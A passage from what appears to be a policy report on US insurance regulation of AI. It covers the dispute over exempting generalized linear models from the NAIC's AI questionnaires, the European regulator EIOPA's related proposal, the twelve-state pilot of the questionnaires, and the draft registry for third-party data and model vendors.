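ACLI is more concerned about the workload. It argues that insurers and regulators already understand these models and that including them would greatly increase reporting for little regulatory benefit. It also wants the definition of an AI system to exclude fixed formulas that can't adapt on their own, and notes that regulators may already review them in rate filings or examinations.

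Whether a model is fixed is a poor test of whether it is AI, because that test would exempt far more than GLMs. An insurer can also train a model made of 500 decision trees and then freeze it. The frozen model can't modify itself and gives identical drivers identical prices, but it is much harder to explain than a GLM. People don't set everything in a GLM either. In the example, a person decided to include age, but the multiplier of 1.5 came from the data. It is more useful to distinguish GLMs by the fact that a person chose the structure and an examiner can read each multiplier.

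The argument about rate filings is stronger. Houdek, the working group's chair, acknowledged that regulators already have a robust framework for reviewing GLMs used in ratemaking. Asking a car insurer to explain the same pricing model again could waste both the insurer's and the regulator's time. But this argument applies less to ACLI's members, because states generally don't review life insurance premiums the way they review car insurance rates.

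### What the actuaries said

Houdek invited representatives of three actuarial organisations to the July meeting. None asked regulators to exempt generalised linear models, although the organisations' members build and review these models.

R. Dale Hall of the Society of Actuaries was the most positive about GLMs' transparency, placing them among the easiest models to explain on a spectrum that also included generative AI. Hall compared validating a GLM to handing in maths homework, because the actuary can show the data, the calculations and how well the model predicts. Hall said a company using generative AI should instead show how the model was trained and that its output is reliable and consistent across repeated runs. Hall considered most AI tools a new variation on models actuaries have long used, and recommended the profession's existing standard on modelling, Actuarial Standard of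 Practice No. 56, as a guide.

Henry Liu of the Casualty Actuarial Society thought generalized linear models' reputation for transparency was "overhyped." Once a model has more than about a dozen variables and 100,000 training records, Liu said, people can see a coefficient but can't explain why it has that value.

One reason is that variables overlap. Suppose the insurer in the example adds years of driving experience to its model. Young drivers tend to have little experience, so the new variable accounts for some of their extra risk, and the multiplier for youth might fall from 1.5 to 1.2. With 40 overlapping variables, it is very hard to tell what any one multiplier measures.

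Liu also questioned Stolyarov's distinction between predictable and unpredictable models. Liu pointed out that a language model's answers vary partly because of a commercial choice by its developer, which is a good reason not to define AI by randomness. Liu added that a GLM could become less predictable too if its data set were so large that the modeller had to train it on a sample. This matters less in practice, because insurers can usually fit a GLM to all their data.

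Spencer Sadkin of the American Academy of Actuaries called the debate over whether GLMs are AI "the wrong discussion." Sadkin said that academics consider GLMs a machine learning technique and that the label makes no difference to the consumer. In Sadkin's view, regulators should base the level of scrutiny on how a company uses a model and how familiar its users are with it. The Academy is working on a paper on this subject.

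Sadkin also disputed that other techniques are necessarily opaque, arguing that anyone can follow a decision tree left or right at each branch. That works for a single tree but helps much less with a model that combines hundreds. For complex models, Sadkin pointed to diagnostics that show how much each variable matters.

Eric Ellsworth, a consumer representative, likewise suggested that whether to call a model AI may be a semantic question compared with what safeguards it needs. Ellsworth wanted to know when a company should freeze the logic of a process instead of relying on a language model whose answers vary.

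Liu recommended tests that work for any kind of model, such as a lift chart. To make one, an insurer could sort its customers by predicted cost, divide them into ten equal groups and compare predicted and actual costs in each group. An examiner can read the chart without knowing whether the predictions came from a GLM or a neural network. A lift chart only shows how well a model predicts costs, so a model could do well on it and still discriminate unfairly.

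A GLM also can't correct bad data, even though its formula is readable. Liu recalled reports from two decades ago that credit information could be wrong about 30 percent of the time. If an insurer rated Liu's roof from satellite images, Liu would want to know that it hadn't used the neighbour's roof by mistake, and would want a chance to contest the result.

### GLMs that rate reviews don't reach

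Insurers also use GLMs outside ratemaking, and Houdek said the current regulatory framework doesn't fully address those uses. For example, the imaginary car insurer from earlier might use a GLM called a logistic regression to estimate the chance that a claim is fraudulent. Its link function is the logarithm of the odds, which are the chance of fraud divided by the chance of no fraud. This link function keeps every prediction between 0 and 100 percent.

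An ordinary claim has a 5 percent chance of fraud, or odds of about 0.053. A new policy multiplies the odds by 1.5, and a certain ZIP code doubles them. A claim on a new policy therefore scores 7.3 percent outside that ZIP code and 13.6 percent inside it. If the company investigates every claim that scores above 10 percent, it treats two customers with otherwise identical claims differently because of where they live.

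This model is simple and transparent, but the ZIP code could still act as a proxy for race. An examiner who saw the formula would quickly notice the doubled odds. But a fraud model doesn't set rates, so examiners reviewing the company's rate filing wouldn't normally see it. ACLI's proposal would also remove the model from the Supplement.

Some GLMs are also built with the help of AI, which their formulas don't show. Houdek relayed a question about whether a company could use AI to find data for a GLM-like model to meet a goal such as lower costs. Liu said such approaches exist, because a company may find it cheaper to run a simple model that it trained with the help of AI. Liu had not seen rate filings in which insurers asked regulators to approve whatever values such a process produced, and thought insurers were probably not using it for ratemaking. AI-trained GLMs are already used elsewhere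 in insurance. If AI selects the variables, Stolyarov's argument that people prescribe the model's structure no longer holds.

### What Europe's insurance authority proposed

ACLI supports its request by citing the European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority (EIOPA), the EU body that coordinates national insurance supervisors. The NAIC and EIOPA discuss AI supervision in an informal joint project, but they work with very different documents. The EU's AI Act is binding law and classifies AI used for risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance as high-risk. Companies using such systems will need documented risk management and human oversight. These duties were postponed and will apply from 2 December 2027, according to the Actuarial Association of Europe (2026).

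In its *Letter to EU institutions on AI Act and EU Insurance legislation* (2026), published on 14 April, EIOPA proposed exempting systems "relying solely on" GLMs or GAMs "under human supervision" from the high-risk category. A law firm note, Focus Team Assicurazioni's *EIOPA* (2026), quotes the proposed amendment. EIOPA argued that these models are transparent and widely used, and don't pose the risks that justify the stricter requirements. According to MLex's *Insurers seek to exclude their risk-assessment models from EU's AI Act* (2026), it also argued that GLMs, in use since the 1980s, are not autonomous.

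EIOPA followed up on 10 July with its *Letter and technical annex on the exclusion of GLMs and GAMs* (2026) to the European Commission. ACLI cites this work for the conclusion that the risks of GLMs and GAMs come mainly from governance and business practices, not from the models' structure.

ACLI is right that EIOPA wants lighter treatment for GLMs, and the comparison is relevant to life insurers because the European rule covers them. But ACLI is asking for a much broader exemption:

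| | EIOPA's April amendment | ACLI's July request |
|---|---|---|
| What GLMs would avoid | The AI Act's high-risk duties | All four of the Supplement's questionnaires |
| Uses covered | Risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance | Any use |
| Condition | Human supervision, with no other type of model in the system | A transparent structure |

Focus Team Assicurazioni notes that EIOPA also favoured the broader option of excluding GLMs from the Act's definition of an AI system. Insurers would still have to follow the EU's other insurance laws. EIOPA (2025) explained in an earlier opinion that the governance and risk management principles in those laws apply whatever technology a company uses. Exempting GLMs from the duties of a high-risk system is also very different from exempting them from an examiner's questions. If the risks come from governance and business practices, regulators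 have a good reason to ask how insurers govern their GLMs, as they do in Exhibit B.

European actuaries support EIOPA, but they disagree about what the law already covers. The Actuarial Association of Europe's press release *The AAE supports EIOPA's call to clarify the application* (2026) interprets the Commission's February 2025 guidelines as placing GLMs outside the core definition of an AI system. The German actuaries' association, DAV (2026), found that the guidelines leave considerable room for interpretation. The Commission published separate draft guidelines on high-risk systems on 19 May, according to Lehtmets (2026). In July the Actuarial Association of Europe (2026) warned that these could still be read to cover standard actuarial techniques. ACLI is therefore relying on a proposal that European supporters were still trying to get accepted.

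The European argument about autonomy also combines human supervision of a model with human review of its individual decisions. The Actuarial Association of Europe points out that people have to calibrate a GLM and make any major changes to it. But once the model is running, an insurer could use it to reject applications automatically. EIOPA's phrase "under human supervision" could refer to either kind of oversight, so it may not guarantee that a person reviews a rejected application.

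### How version 5.0 handles the dispute

Version 5.0 of the NAIC's Supplement, released six weeks after ACLI's letter, still includes GLMs. A new passage describes them as a machine learning technique and warns that they are "not without risk of causing unfair discrimination". Insurers should therefore control the quality of their data, validate the models and monitor how they perform. The Supplement's definitions treat machine learning as a kind of AI, so GLMs count as AI under the Supplement.

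The new text mostly makes the coverage of GLMs explicit. ACLI had asked for an exemption because it thought the previous version already covered them. Law360's *NAIC Expands Insurer AI Evaluation Pilot To Machine Learning*, published in September, presented the revision as a bigger change.

ACLI had also suggested defining an AI model as a component that "implements AI technology," which would have let an insurer argue that a GLM doesn't qualify. The definition in version 5.0 makes this argument harder because it depends on whether a model learns from data, and a GLM does.

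The drafters made a concession on how much insurers may have to report. If the separate GLM columns in Exhibit A show that a company uses no other models, and the state has already reviewed the prices its GLMs produce, the examiner can reasonably stop at Exhibit A. But GLMs are not automatically exempt from the other exhibits, and Exhibit C, on high-risk models, lists "GLM" as an example of a model type.

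Insurers have to count their generalized linear models (GLMs) unless a regulator removes the GLM columns, but each regulator decides how much more insurers will have to explain. One state could ignore a company's GLMs while another requests details of every one, and both would be consistent with the Supplement.

The categories also leave it unclear where some models belong. GAMs, which generalize GLMs, don't have their own column, so an insurer might put a GAM under "other" models or argue that it belongs with the GLMs. The AI-trained models Liu described would probably go in the GLM column because of their form, so an examiner who skipped that column would miss them. Asking whether a person or an algorithm chose the variables would help identify them.

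Regulators could reduce duplicate work without exempting generalized linear models (GLMs) as a class. They may accept information a company has already submitted, so a car insurer could refer them to the rate filing for its pricing GLMs. The examiner could then spend the time saved asking how the insurer's fraud model, which would have no such filing, uses ZIP codes.

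## The twelve-state pilot and the revision of the Supplement

Regulators put off settling several disputes about the questionnaires, such as how broadly to define an effect on consumers, until they had tried the forms on real companies. Twelve states began the trial in March 2026: California, Colorado, Connecticut, Florida, Iowa, Louisiana, Maryland, Pennsylvania, Rhode Island, Vermont, Virginia and Wisconsin.

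In February, the participating states set out five aims in the NAIC's *AI Systems Evaluation Tool Pilot* (2026). They wanted to know whether the forms help insurers explain their AI governance, and whether they help regulators understand how companies use and control AI. They also wanted to improve the forms, develop long-term recommendations for market conduct and financial reviews, and find out what training regulators need. A test could give a negative answer only to the first two, and the states didn't say what result would count as negative.

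The pilot states volunteered and probably aren't typical. Their number grew from ten in December 2025 to twelve by June, with California the last to join. They include the home states of the working group's chair and both vice-chairs, and Pennsylvania, whose commissioner chaired the working group while it drafted the forms in 2025. Officials in these states know the forms unusually well and have reason to want them to succeed. A department that first sees the questions after adoption may find them harder to use.

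### The companies, the calls and the survey

The states concentrated on domestic insurers, those based in the state that sends the questions. They planned to include property and casualty, life and health insurers, and to spend most of their time on AI that could seriously harm consumers or a company's finances. Vermont's Mary Block said in December that her state would add the forms to examinations it had already planned rather than call special ones for the pilot, according to NAIC minutes. An examination calendar is set without regard to how companies use AI, so following it gives a fairer sample than picking companies already known for good or bad practice.

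It is unclear how many companies took part. *NAIC's 2026 AI evaluation pilot moves ahead as industry balks* (Hilton, 2025) reported that ten insurance companies would participate, but the minutes of the meeting it covered refer to ten states, so this was probably a misunderstanding. The NAIC's June and August updates don't give a number. By 1 June every pilot state had sent questions to its companies or was doing so, which suggests that at least a dozen took part.

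Ommen, one of the vice-chairs, had expected the states to confer every quarter, and the February plan provided for monthly meetings, but the states talked nearly every week. Coral Manning of Wisconsin told the working group in June that they used the calls to share what they expected companies to answer, according to NAIC minutes. The states also received training in data science, compliance and governance. Block had said beforehand that they would discuss their experience with the forms but not confidential information about companies. In August, Nicole Crockett of Florida said collaboration between the states had made the pilot effective.

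The calls were a good way to improve the forms, but they make the pilot a less realistic test. An examiner who can ask eleven other states every week what a question means will have fewer problems than one who has only the instructions.

Companies could comment until 30 September through a central survey, which each state sent to the insurers it had questioned. Miranda Motter of AHIP, the health insurers' trade association, had asked in February for a formal way to collect such feedback. One weakness of the survey is that a company under examination may hesitate to tell its own regulator that the questions are badly written. Trade associations can be blunter, because no insurance department examines them.

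### Examinations in some states, questionnaires in others

Some states used the forms in market conduct or financial examinations they had already planned, others sent them as a separate questionnaire, and some did both. Each state could change the questions or add its own. A few had sent nothing by June because they were waiting for an examination to start.

These differences make the companies' answers hard to compare. Suppose an insurer in one state reports 40 AI models during an examination, while a similar insurer in another state reports 15 in a separate questionnaire. The first insurer may use more AI, but its examiners may also have found models in its files that it had left out, or the second state may have removed half the rows from the table. Anyone comparing the two figures would need to know what each state asked and how it checked the answers.

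The variation matters less for finding unclear questions. If companies misunderstand the same term in an examination and in a questionnaire, the term is probably unclear. By June the states had identified several weaknesses, including loose definitions, the wording on materiality, and unclear requests for information in Exhibit A. Lindsey Stephani of NAMIC, the mutual insurers' association, said the industry was hearing similar feedback.

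The pilot is less useful for judging whether the forms improve an examination, because the February plan did not include a comparison between examinations that used the forms and those in which examiners asked about AI in their own words.

### The objections of December 2025

Eight trade associations, which together represent most kinds of insurers and reinsurers, objected to the pilot before it began. They listed five concerns in a joint letter dated 5 December, *NAIC Big Data and AI (H) Working Group's AI Systems Evaluation Tool* (ACLI, AHIP, APCIA, BCBSA, CAI, IRI, NAMIC and RAA, 2025). Regulators responded at their meeting two days later and in the February plan.

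| Objection | Regulators' reply | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| The pilot was voluntary for regulators but compulsory for companies | Barbara Richardson of Arizona agreed that it should be optional; Ommen said it would build on the consistency the Model Bulletin had created | The February plan gave companies no right to decline |
| It had no fixed duration | The February plan set a period from January to September 2026 | It started in March, and some states could run past September |
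| States could use the forms in both financial and market conduct examinations | Miguel Romero of the NAIC's staff said regulators lacked the resources for two tools and might split the forms later | Version 5.0 is still a single document |
| States could apparently penalise companies for what the answers revealed | Richardson was willing to exempt only problems with the answers themselves | The February plan contained no exemption |
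| The pilot might begin before companies could comment on the final draft | Ommen said a third version was likely but left further comment to the chair | The working group took comments on a new draft at two meetings in February |

The associations cited three earlier NAIC pilots that were also voluntary for companies. These covered the Own Risk and Solvency Assessment in 2014, a questionnaire on insurers' computer systems in 2015, and the yearly corporate governance disclosure in 2016. The associations suggested that companies due for a financial examination in 2026 would be natural volunteers.

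A voluntary pilot would probably have drawn insurers with a complete AI inventory and a written AIS Program, and left out the companies regulators most need to hear from. Questions that work well for the volunteers could still confuse a company that has only just started using AI, which is the kind that most worries Imsirovic, the AM Best analyst.

Compulsion also has a drawback, because a company that fears a penalty will answer as cautiously as it can. Silverstein advised insurers to see a pilot request partly as an early examination-style inquiry that could influence what regulators examine later. Companies that followed this advice may have answered less candidly than volunteers would have.

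Richardson's distinction would have been a sensible compromise on penalties. A state would not penalise a company for miscounting its models on an unfamiliar form, but could still act if it learned from the answers that the company had unlawfully denied claims, which a regulator can hardly ignore. But Arizona was not a pilot state, and the pilot states did not include the distinction in their plan. They noted instead that the pilot would not stop any of them from taking other regulatory action on AI.

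Actuaries were more favourable than the trade associations. The American Academy of Actuaries (2025) had supported a pilot in 2026, provided that regulators used the experience to refine the forms. Ommen also thought companies outside the pilot could use the forms' questions to audit themselves and be better prepared for a regulator's inquiry.

### Repeated requests

Insurers worried throughout that several states would ask them for the same information. In December the life insurers' council, ACLI, proposed requiring regulators to accept anything a company had submitted to another state in the previous 12 months, unless they had a specific reason not to. Dan Bumpus of Virginia objected that a company's operations change quickly, so an older answer might no longer apply. Regulators settled on wording that allows but doesn't require them to accept an earlier answer.

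The Committee of Annuity Insurers proposed a paragraph saying that an insurer's home state should handle questions about financial risk, while other states should ask only about harm to consumers. Jamie Walker of Texas said this accurately described how states already coordinate financial regulation. Other regulators thought the paragraph was unnecessary, and the group added a general reference to the three handbooks instead.

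The complaints continued in February, according to NAIC minutes. Snyder, of the property and casualty insurers' association, feared that different states would make repetitive requests. Motter asked regulators to consider which companies belong to the same group, so that they wouldn't question one legal entity twice. Randi Chapman of the Blue Cross Blue Shield Association warned that the pilot could conflict with insurers' annual statement filing season. Houdek, the working group's chair, replied that the states would coordinate as much as possible and that the pilot should start after 1 March.

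The states kept to the later start date and coordinated their requests to companies that were part of a larger group. This was fairly easy for twelve states that talked nearly every week and mostly questioned their own domestic insurers, but it shows little about what would happen if about fifty departments had the forms. Any state where an insurer sells policies can open a market conduct examination, and most of those states would not have been on the pilot states' calls.

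Even within one state, companies may have to answer similar questions twice. In November 2026 California's insurance department announced a separate AI survey of insurers, with answers due by 30 December, according to Insurance Journal's *California Seeks Insurer Input on AI Use, Public Workshop Planned* (2026). The survey covers how insurers use and govern AI and what part outside vendors play, all of which overlaps with the Supplement. The department wants to learn whether consumers need more safeguards. An insurer that took part in California's pilot could reasonably ask to reuse its answers.

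Connecticut, another pilot state, has gone further by proposing its own requirements. Insurers there would have to keep testing AI used in underwriting and claims, and be able to halt unauthorised AI actions (Rodriguez, 2026, *Connecticut proposes ongoing testing of AI in underwriting and claims*).

### Keeping the answers confidential

Snyder told regulators in December that confidentiality was among the most important issues for his association's members. Completed forms could reveal how a company prices its policies or which claims it investigates, and competitors would value both. ACLI wanted the forms to include more detailed protections. Block objected to citing an NAIC model law on confidentiality because some states have not adopted it, and thought each state should rely on its own statutes. Matthew Gendron of Rhode Island agreed.

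The choice between an examination and a separate questionnaire also matters to companies because examination material is generally confidential. A state that sends the forms outside an examination has to rely on another law for confidentiality, and these laws vary. The February plan promised protection under the rules of the state "administering the exam", which left unclear what would protect companies that received only a questionnaire. Version 5.0 bases the promise on the authority of the "requesting state", which covers both cases.

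Confidentiality laws restrict what officials may release, but they don't prevent theft. The cybersecurity incident at the NAIC in the summer of 2026 was a reminder of this, although the working group's August minutes don't mention the incident. Insurers send their answers to the state that issued the forms, so a breach at the NAIC would expose those answers only if someone had stored copies there. State departments can also be breached. An inventory showing which of an insurer's systems approve payments would be useful to a criminal, so examiners have good reason to request only what they need.

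### What the states have published about the results

Daniel Mathis of Iowa said in December 2025 that he expected a public report on the pilot. Ommen doubted that many interim reports would be useful, given the limited number of companies. The NAIC's publications through August 2026 consist mainly of minutes, slides and a staff summary of the changes in version 5.0.

They contain encouraging opinions but few findings. In June Houdek described the engagement of regulators and companies as very positive, and Manning said the forms had worked well in letting states adapt their questions to individual companies. Both were helping to run the pilot. The staff summary, published by the NAIC, attributes several changes to feedback from the pilot but doesn't describe the feedback. Readers therefore can't tell, for example, whether regulators added the question about staff cuts because of something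 they found at a company or because a consumer representative had raised the issue.

The states have good reason to keep individual answers confidential, but they could publish totals without identifying anyone, such as how many companies received each exhibit, how many completed it and how long it took. The most useful figure would be the number of AI models that companies left out of their answers but examiners found. The pilot was a chance to learn how common such omissions are, at least in the states that used the forms in examinations.

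The published material also doesn't show whether any state found unfair discrimination or a serious failure of controls. The lack of reported findings isn't evidence that the companies' AI was sound, because some states had only sent questionnaires, and examinations that began during the pilot may have continued after it.

Ommen compared the pilot to his earlier work on annuity sales, in which each company review gave regulators ideas for further guidance. By that more modest standard, the pilot was useful because it led to clearer definitions and more precise requests. Regulators would need the missing figures to show that the forms also produce accurate answers.

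### From Tool to Supplement

The questionnaires went through four versions before the first revision based on the pilot.

| Version | Date | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| First draft | 7 July 2025 | Published for comment |
| 2.0 | 5 November 2025 | Sent out with regulators' replies to the comments; edited on screen on 7 December |
| 3.0 | Early 2026 | Included the December edits |
| 4.0 | March 2026 | Used in the pilot |
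| 5.0 | 31 August 2026 | Published for comment until 29 September |
| 6.0 | Planned for October 2026 | A second comment period, of 14 days |
| 7.0 | Planned for November 2026 | For possible adoption |

*A Look At NAIC's Proposed Tool For Evaluation Of Insurer AI* (Pruitt, Wilson-Bilik and Bloomstone, 2025) gives the date of the first draft, and *The White House's Gold Eagle Initiative Scales Back* (Faegre Drinker, 2026) gives the comment deadline for version 5.0.

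Regulators fixed some mistakes after insurers commented. In the February draft, regulators had tried to reassure companies that Exhibit B would not create new obligations, but wrote that its questions "do not create a requirement" that a company's governance framework "is inadequate", which makes no sense. Karin Gyger of ACLI asked what the sentence was for, and Manning suggested the clearer wording that regulators now use.

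Regulators also changed the title of Exhibit B. The February draft used the phrase "AI Systems Governance Risk Assessment Framework", although the Model Bulletin calls for insurers to have an AIS Program. A company could have wondered whether it needed two sets of documents. Version 5.0 uses the Bulletin's term in the title, but the introduction to the checklist still uses the older phrase.

The forms grew in other respects. Insurers had repeatedly asked for a narrower scope, and regulators removed two rows from the main table in Exhibit A, one for legal and compliance work and one for tools used by the agents and brokers who sell insurance. In December, Motter had suggested deleting both. But regulators doubled the number of columns that require a count. The February table had 15 rows and four such columns, so a full answer contained 60 numbers. Version 5.0 has 13 rows and eight such columns,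 which brings the total to 104.

Many of those numbers would be zero, and a regulator may delete columns or accept an inventory instead. But a company that receives the whole table has more to count than it would have had in February. The extra detail saves work overall only if it lets regulators stop after Exhibit A often enough.

The tool's name changed during the pilot. Slides for the working group's 22 July meeting still called it the "AI Systems Evaluation Tool", but by the August meeting it had become the AI Risk Evaluation Supplement, according to the NAIC's *Meeting Summary Report* (2026). The NAIC's staff did not explain the new name in their summary of changes. They said that, after comments about when regulators would use the document, they had added text to emphasise that it supplements the existing handbooks.

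The new name reflects the same point and is more accurate. The questionnaires collect answers that examiners have to evaluate themselves. They don't produce a score or a verdict on an insurer's AI, although "evaluation tool" suggests that they do.

### The timetable for adoption

Regulators planned to consider adopting version 7.0 at the Fall National Meeting in Dallas, scheduled for 14 to 17 November. They planned to hold a final meeting on comments the week before.

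This schedule left regulators little time to use what they learned from the pilot. Version 5.0 drew on feedback they received up to 1 August, two months before the company survey closed. The comment period on that version ended a day before the survey did, so commenters could not have seen the full results even if the NAIC had published them. Regulators planned to use the later survey responses in version 6.0, which was to have the shorter comment period.

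A longer schedule would have allowed the states to publish a report first and take comments on the evidence as well as the wording. It would also have left other states longer without a common set of questions, while insurers continued to adopt AI. Regulators reduced the risk of moving quickly by planning to keep revising the forms. NAIC staff expected some states to still be running their pilots after 30 September, and expected to use lessons from those pilots in later versions of the Supplement.

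## Registering the vendors of data and models

An insurer that buys a pricing model rather than building its own often can't show regulators the formula, because the vendor treats it as a trade secret. Michael McKenney of Pennsylvania said on 12 August 2026 that insurers don't have access to vendors' data sets or the details of their models, according to NAIC minutes. The insurers still have to show that the resulting prices are lawful.

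Regulators could ask the vendor instead, but insurance law mostly gives them authority over insurers. At a privacy meeting the next day, Elizabeth Kelleher Dwyer of Rhode Island asked how regulators could impose requirements on service providers they have no authority over. Wes Bissett, who represents independent insurance agents, replied that legislatures could give that authority to attorneys general or insurance departments.

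For now, regulators mostly have to pressure vendors through the insurers that use them. NAIC (2025) describes a case in which regulators drafted a bulletin barring insurers from using a vendor that had not supplied some information. The information arrived soon afterwards, and the regulators dropped the bulletin. A registry of vendors would give regulators a more routine way to get such information.

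### Visibility, control and portability

Imsirovic, the AM Best analyst, raised questions about visibility, control and portability when an insurer depends on a vendor. Suppose a home insurer buys a roof score from 1 to 10, which a vendor calculates from aerial photos. The insurer has visibility if it can see how the score works and when the vendor changes it. It has control if it can test a new version, correct a wrong score or stop using the score for some customers. It has portability if it can move to another supplier. Moving may be slow if the insurer's filed prices depend on the score, because the insurer would have to develop and file new ones.

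An insurer can also lose access to a product that works well. Jim DeMarco of Microsoft told the NAIC's innovation committee in August about an AI model that could no longer be exported from the United States. A company whose claims process abroad depended on such a model would have needed a replacement quickly.

Imsirovic also pointed out that one supplier's error can affect many insurers. If 30 companies buy the roof score and a faulty update causes it to count shadows as damage, several of them may turn down the same homeowner because of that error. An examiner using the Supplement would ask one insurer at a time about its vendors and might mistake the supplier's error for the insurer's own.

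Gennady Stolyarov of Nevada described a real case to regulators in February, according to the minutes in NAIC's *Third-Party Data and Models (H) Working Group* (2026). A vendor supplied insurers with driving violations from the motor vehicle departments of Nevada and other states. States differ in how they treat violations in commercial vehicles, and insurers used the records without understanding which violations they could charge for under Nevada law. Even accurate records could therefore lead several insurers to overcharge the same drivers.

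Vendors can also depend on insurers. Erica Eversman of the Automotive Education & Policy Institute, a consumer group, recalled a federal inquiry into a merger of car claims vendors that dates back to 2003. One vendor argued that it couldn't abuse its market position because insurers had so much economic power over it. Eversman said insurers had also paid vendors $500,000 to $600,000 to develop software for them. An insurer that can finance its vendor's software can probably also negotiate access to it, but a small insurer buying a standard product can't.

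### From a requirement to an invitation

Regulators from Colorado, Florida, Iowa, Pennsylvania and Vermont wrote the first draft, NAIC's *Risk-Based Regulatory Framework for Third-Party Data and Model Vendors* (2025), and published it on 9 December for 60 days of comment. It would have required vendors to register before insurers could use their products. It covered six insurance functions across all lines of business, including utilization review, in which a health insurer checks whether a treatment is necessary.

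The working group received 23 comment letters. Many commenters opposed compulsory registration, warning that it would raise costs and reduce competition. The American Council of Life Insurers wrote that the approach was "unsupported by statutory authority" and didn't identify the gap it was meant to fill, according to an excerpt published by the NAIC. Kristin Abbott of the American Property Casualty Insurance Association expected vendors that don't focus on US insurers to refuse to comply, leaving insurers with fewer tools.

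Most industry speakers in February wanted a narrower scope, but they disagreed on how narrow. Laura Panesso of ISO/Verisk, a large supplier of insurance data and models, suggested limiting it to pricing and underwriting, where states already review filings. ACLI wanted to keep claims but leave out data vendors. NAMIC, the mutual insurers' association, also wanted to leave out data vendors, and to cover only pricing and underwriting models.

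Consumer representatives argued the opposite. Eric Ellsworth said that a focus on pricing and underwriting suits property and casualty insurance better than health insurance, and that poor data bought for a purpose such as marketing can do serious harm before anyone understands it. He compared a light compulsory registration to the forms companies already fill in when they take on a new client. Eversman wanted regulators to cover claims, because consumers who complain about how an insurer valued a damaged car are told that the regulator has no mandate to investigate the software.

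According to the NAIC, the group agreed on 23 March to start with a registry focused on governance and a common national framework for pricing and underwriting. It published the second draft, the NAIC's *Regulatory Framework for Third-Party Data and Model Vendors* (2026), on 8 July.

| | December 2025 draft | July 2026 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Registration | Required before insurers may use the product | Voluntary, but encouraged |
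| Lines of insurance | Property and casualty, life, health | Property and casualty |
| Functions | Pricing, underwriting, claims, utilization review, marketing, fraud detection | Pricing and underwriting |
| Review of the vendor's governance | Approval by a body the drafters left blank | No approval step |
| Filing of models and data | At the state's discretion, depending on risk | Required if an insurer uses them, in the insurer's filing or the vendor's |
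| Yearly attestation | By a senior officer, to each state | By a senior leader with technical expertise, through the registry |

ISO/Verisk got the scope it had asked for. The framework no longer covers life insurance, so ACLI's members are out of it for now. But regulators kept data vendors in and made the language on filing stricter. Under the December draft, filing was "not automatically assumed", and Sandra Darby of Maine objected that the draft didn't make clear that states would continue to require vendors' models to be filed and approved before use.

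Jason Lapham of Colorado, who chairs the group, told its 16 July meeting that pricing and underwriting came first because vendors' models are common and consequential there, and because states have experience reviewing them. He described the draft as the first phase and said other functions were still under consideration. When Tyler Hobbitzell of the Blue Cross Blue Shield Association asked in August that regulators evaluate any other line independently, Lapham said that was the plan.

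### How the July draft would work

The July draft covers vendors that supply pricing models, underwriting models, pricing data or underwriting data, and one company can fall into several of these categories. It defines a vendor as anyone "other than a licensee" who supplies such a product without taking on the insurance risk. The output of one vendor's model counts as data when it feeds another model, so the roof vendor would be covered even if it sold its score only to a company that builds pricing models. The vendor that passed on Nevada's driving records would also be covered. Read literally, the draft would cover the motor vehicle department itself, because the drafters removed the December version's exclusion of government bodies.

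A vendor that registers would describe its legal entity, owners and responsible officers in a registry run by the NAIC, and list the insurers that have bought its products. It would also describe how it governs its models and data, consistent with the NAIC's AI principles and the Model Bulletin. The description of a model would include its purpose, assumptions, inputs, limitations, performance and validation. The description of data would include their accuracy, their completeness, how well they represent the population, and an auditable record of their origin. The vendor should also explain how consumers can see and correct their records.

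By registering, a vendor gives regulators a contact and commits to answering their questions by deadlines that the draft doesn't specify. Most of the technical detail comes only on request. Regulators could ask for technical documentation, the results of validation and of any tests for fairness or bias, change logs, and anything else they reasonably need to evaluate a filing.

Filing prices is a separate step. If an insurer uses the roof score, either the insurer must include the model in its own filing or the vendor must file it directly with the state, whichever the regulator prefers. The drafters state that this doesn't change any state's filing requirements, but Lapham described it in July as an additional requirement. The two statements are hard to reconcile for a state that doesn't currently ask for vendors' models. Where a state can only review an insurer's rates, the regulator would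 treat the vendor's filing as part of the insurer's, and the insurer would have to show that the score leads to actuarially sound rates.

Each year the vendor would update its entry, and a senior leader with technical expertise would attest that the governance programme works and that the products comply with insurance law in every state where insurers use them. The requirement of technical expertise follows a February comment by Wanchin Chou of Connecticut, who doubted that a chief executive could sign such a statement and preferred a chief actuary or chief data scientist. Between attestations, the vendor would report material changes to a model or data set, including the decision to retire a model.

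A vendor faces no direct penalty for not registering. But if it fails to give a regulator information about its data or model, the regulator may prohibit insurers from using the product to price or underwrite any property and casualty insurance in the state. A vendor that doesn't register but answers every request would avoid this ban. It would apparently also avoid having to submit the yearly attestation and notices of changes, since both go through the registry.

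### Neither a licence nor an approval

An insurer's licence lets the state examine the company, discipline it and stop it from doing business. The registry would give states none of these powers over vendors. According to Foley & Lardner's *NAIC Spring 2026 Meeting* (2026), regulators said in March that registration was meant to make vendors more transparent to them without the comprehensive oversight of licensing. A licence in every state would be far more expensive for a small vendor than registration.

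Registration would not mean that anyone had approved the model. In July, the lawyer Scott Kosnoff of Faegre Drinker asked whether NAIC staff would only check that a vendor had submitted the documents or also judge whether its governance was adequate. Lapham said this was still open and depended partly on how much review work states were comfortable handing over. Anthony Habayeb of the AI governance company Monitaur said the draft seemed to describe a structured repository with no active review, and Lapham agreed. The NAIC already has a team that reviews models when a state asks, but the team gives technical guidance and leaves the decision to the state.

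Ellsworth asked about data aggregators that hold a lot of personal information but know little about insurance regulation. Lapham assumed that registration would depend on having proper governance processes, but acknowledged that the draft doesn't explain what happens if a vendor lacks them. If nobody reviews the documents, such a vendor could register by writing a good description, much as an insurer could do well on Exhibit B with good paperwork.

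The main risk is that insurers will treat "registered" as a mark of quality. Alston & Bird (2026) notes that the registry isn't intended to relieve insurers of their duty to check their vendors. Under the July draft, insurers must still decide whether a model suits their customers, validate and monitor it, make sure the data they buy are accurate enough for the purpose, and comply with the law on pricing and unfair discrimination. Insurers keep these duties partly because only they know how they use the product. For example, one home insurer might respond to a roof score of 9 by sending an inspector, while another might cancel the policy.

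The framework would do little to help insurers validate vendors' models, which they have to do. McKenney presented it as an advantage that vendors could give regulators the details while keeping them confidential from insurers. Richie Frederick of Florida said insurers also need transparency, at least enough to have confidence in the tools they use. The draft tells insurers to secure access through their contracts with vendors, but it doesn't require vendors to agree.

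Regulators would probably benefit most from the list of customers. If Pennsylvania found that the roof score mistook shadows for damage, it could see which insurers in the state had bought the score and question all of them. Other states might not learn of the problem, though, and each might have to discover it for itself. Raymond Guzman of Maryland asked in July whether one state could see how other states had responded to a vendor's filing, and Lapham wasn't sure that the draft provided for this.

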